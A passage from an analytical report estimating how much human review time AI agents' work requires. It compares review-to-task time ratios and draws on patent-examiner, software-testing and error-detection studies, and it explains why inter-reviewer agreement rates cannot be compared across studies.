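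No study in the table gives separate review times for good and bad work by the same agent. AgentHorizon offers slight evidence that success is harder to confirm than failure. Its reviewers confirmed all 850 intended failures, at 15 minutes each, but the researchers dropped 327 of the 850 intended successes because of doubts nobody could resolve. However, the failures were easy to confirm by design, because each recording was paired with an instruction for a different task.

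### Whether the ratio falls on longer tasks

For long tasks, the estimated review time depends heavily on how it grows with the length of the task. The simplest assumption is a constant ratio. With GDPval's ratio,

R = 0.27H,

so a 27-hour task, the time horizon METR reported for the best public models in November 2026, needs about 7.3 hours of review.

Alternatively, a reviewer might need a fixed amount of time to learn the brief and open the files, plus an amount that grows more slowly than the task. Suppose the fixed part is one hour and the rest grows with the square root of the task time. Then, with both times in hours,

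R = 1 + 0.315√H.

The one hour and the square root are assumptions, and the 0.315 makes the formula match GDPval's average times.

| Task time | Review time, constant ratio | Review time, fixed cost and slow growth | Ratio with fixed cost and slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.72 |
| 6.7 hours (GDPval's average) | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.27 |
| 27 hours | 7.3 hours | 2.6 hours | 0.10 |
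| 100 hours | 27 hours | 4.1 hours | 0.04 |

For the 27-hour task, three reviews at $90 an hour would cost about $1,970 with a constant ratio and $710 with the other formula.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that review time must grow at least in proportion to the task, because a larger task produces more output and any meaningful check has to cover some fraction of it. That fraction can shrink as the reviewer learns to trust the agent, but learning how far to trust it also takes experience proportional to the size of the work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that research can be even harder to check, because a reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's chain of reasoning, and skipping part of it can hide an error that later steps build on. If longer tasks also involve deeper reasoning, the ratio could rise.

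But a longer task doesn't always leave more to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent run with 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the run: the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A reviewer with a reliable list of such changes could start with those two. The paper also notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. A reviewer reading the full trace would then need much longer, although a person would need the same time to do the task.

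Choosing between the two formulas requires both the review time and the task time for many tasks of the same kind. METR has not published the review times from *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A bonus for reviews that peers rated as high quality should have discouraged skimming, but the times are for small code fixes and would be of little use for estimating how long it takes to review a 27-hour task.

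The available evidence relates review time to the number of steps. Reading times for short and long traces fit a fixed amount of time plus a steady increase with each step. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied people overseeing agent tasks of 8 to 16 steps. People who checked partway through, instead of only at the end, spent 38 percent less time on each check because they only had to consider the latest steps. If each check covered half as many steps, about a quarter of the time for a full check didn't depend on the number of steps. Whole tasks lasted only about four and a half minutes, so the result may not apply to work that takes days.

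If the ratio falls as the work gets longer, that could also mean reviewers are missing more. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which large code changes made reviewers worse at detecting defects.

### What extra review time buys

The largest study of what happens when reviewers get less time is by Frakes and Wasserman, who followed individual patent examiners through their promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications. Each move up a pay grade cut an examiner's time per application by 10 to 15 percent. From GS-7 to GS-14, that time fell by roughly half, and the share of applications granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources.

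The office usually assigns applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners probably didn't just get better applications. Some promotions also let examiners sign off their own decisions, which could make them more lenient, but other promotions cut their time without giving them that authority.

Frakes and Wasserman infer that some of the extra patents were mistakes, partly because owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less. A commentary on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, reports that later court challenges and decisions by foreign patent offices also suggest more mistakes. Applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by hurried examiners, so the errors seem to be mainly patents granted wrongly. An examiner has to grant a patent unless there is a reason to refuse it, much like a code reviewer who approves any change they find no fault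 with.

For compound tools, a GS-7 examiner gets 9.5 more hours per application than a GS-14 examiner, or 950 more hours per 100 applications. If the average effect holds in that field, those hours prevent at most 9 to 19 grants, which works out to at least 50 to 106 hours per prevented grant. The extra time can still be worthwhile, because a bad patent can lead to years of litigation. The Jotwell commentary cites an estimate that more examination effort would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in prosecution and litigation costs.

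*Counting the Bandages* measured more directly how many errors were caught, but it also used an AI reviewer. Each brief contained one wrong figure, and the reviewer could look up only a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. The paper tested four limits, with 25 briefs at each.

| Lookups allowed | Errors caught | Errors predicted by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
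| 3 | 48% | 62% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% |

The curve is 1 − e^(−V/3.1), where V is the number of lookups, so each extra lookup should find fewer errors than the one before. The fit is rough because the first lookup caught 32 percent of the errors and each later one added about the same amount, eight or nine percentage points on average. Nine lookups covered every line, but reviewers can rarely check every line of a consultant's report or a large program.

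Experiments with people give less clear results. In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues had 54 students review software requirements and write test cases, with and without a reward for finishing early. Under time pressure, the students found more defects per minute but fewer in total, though the drop in the total was not statistically significant. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, so hurrying may still have done harm. Most of the students had also never reviewed requirements before the course.

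Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus worth an hour's pay for accuracy. These participants took longer over each sentence, but their accuracy on sentences the AI was unsure about rose only from 67.3 to 68.9 percent, which could have been chance. On the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, it rose from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. Extra effort apparently helped most on the hardest items, though the participants were crowd workers, not experts.

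It may be better to spend the extra time on more reviewers. *More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) compared students who tested software for two hours with students who could take as long as they liked. Five people working two hours each found 71 percent more defects than one person working 9.9 hours. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of such experiments, quotes the study's estimate that a group of hurried testers could match one unhurried tester with 59 percent less effort. But someone has to remove the duplicate and false reports, and the working conditions of the two groups of students differed in more than the time limit.

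This gain depends on combining everything the testers found. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index combine grades or verdicts instead. If only one of three reviewers notices that a cash-flow model counts a loan twice, the other two can outvote that reviewer. For subtle faults, three reviewers who share their findings before voting should do better than three who only submit a verdict.

### Why agreement rates cannot be ranked

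The studies' agreement rates can't be compared directly because they measure different things. GDPval's 71 percent counts a win paired with a tie as half an agreement, the Remote Labor Index's 94.4 percent comes from work that almost always failed, and LongRCA Bench's 40.3 percent counts only cases where two people chose the same step out of about 156. Lù and colleagues didn't collect independent verdicts from two people for AgentHorizon, so it has no agreement rate.

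The number of decisions greatly affects how often experts agree on a whole rubric. Suppose two experts agree on each criterion 95 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent. On a rubric with 30 criteria, they agree on every one only 21 percent of the time. Their agreement rate could therefore be reported as either 95 or 21 percent, depending on whether it is measured per criterion or across the whole rubric.

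Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem, because Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, depends on how much of the work is good as well as on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose two reviewers each give the correct verdict 90 percent of the time, whether the work is good or bad, and their errors are independent. They agree 82 percent of the time. If half the work is good, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.64. If only 5 percent of the work is good, chance agreement rises to 76 percent and kappa falls to 0.25.

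Agreement also depends on whether the reviewers started from scratch, and in TRAIL and Counsel they did not. Two hurried reviewers can agree perfectly because they both missed the same error. To compare two review methods fairly, researchers would need independent reviewers to try both on the same work, with errors the researchers already know about.
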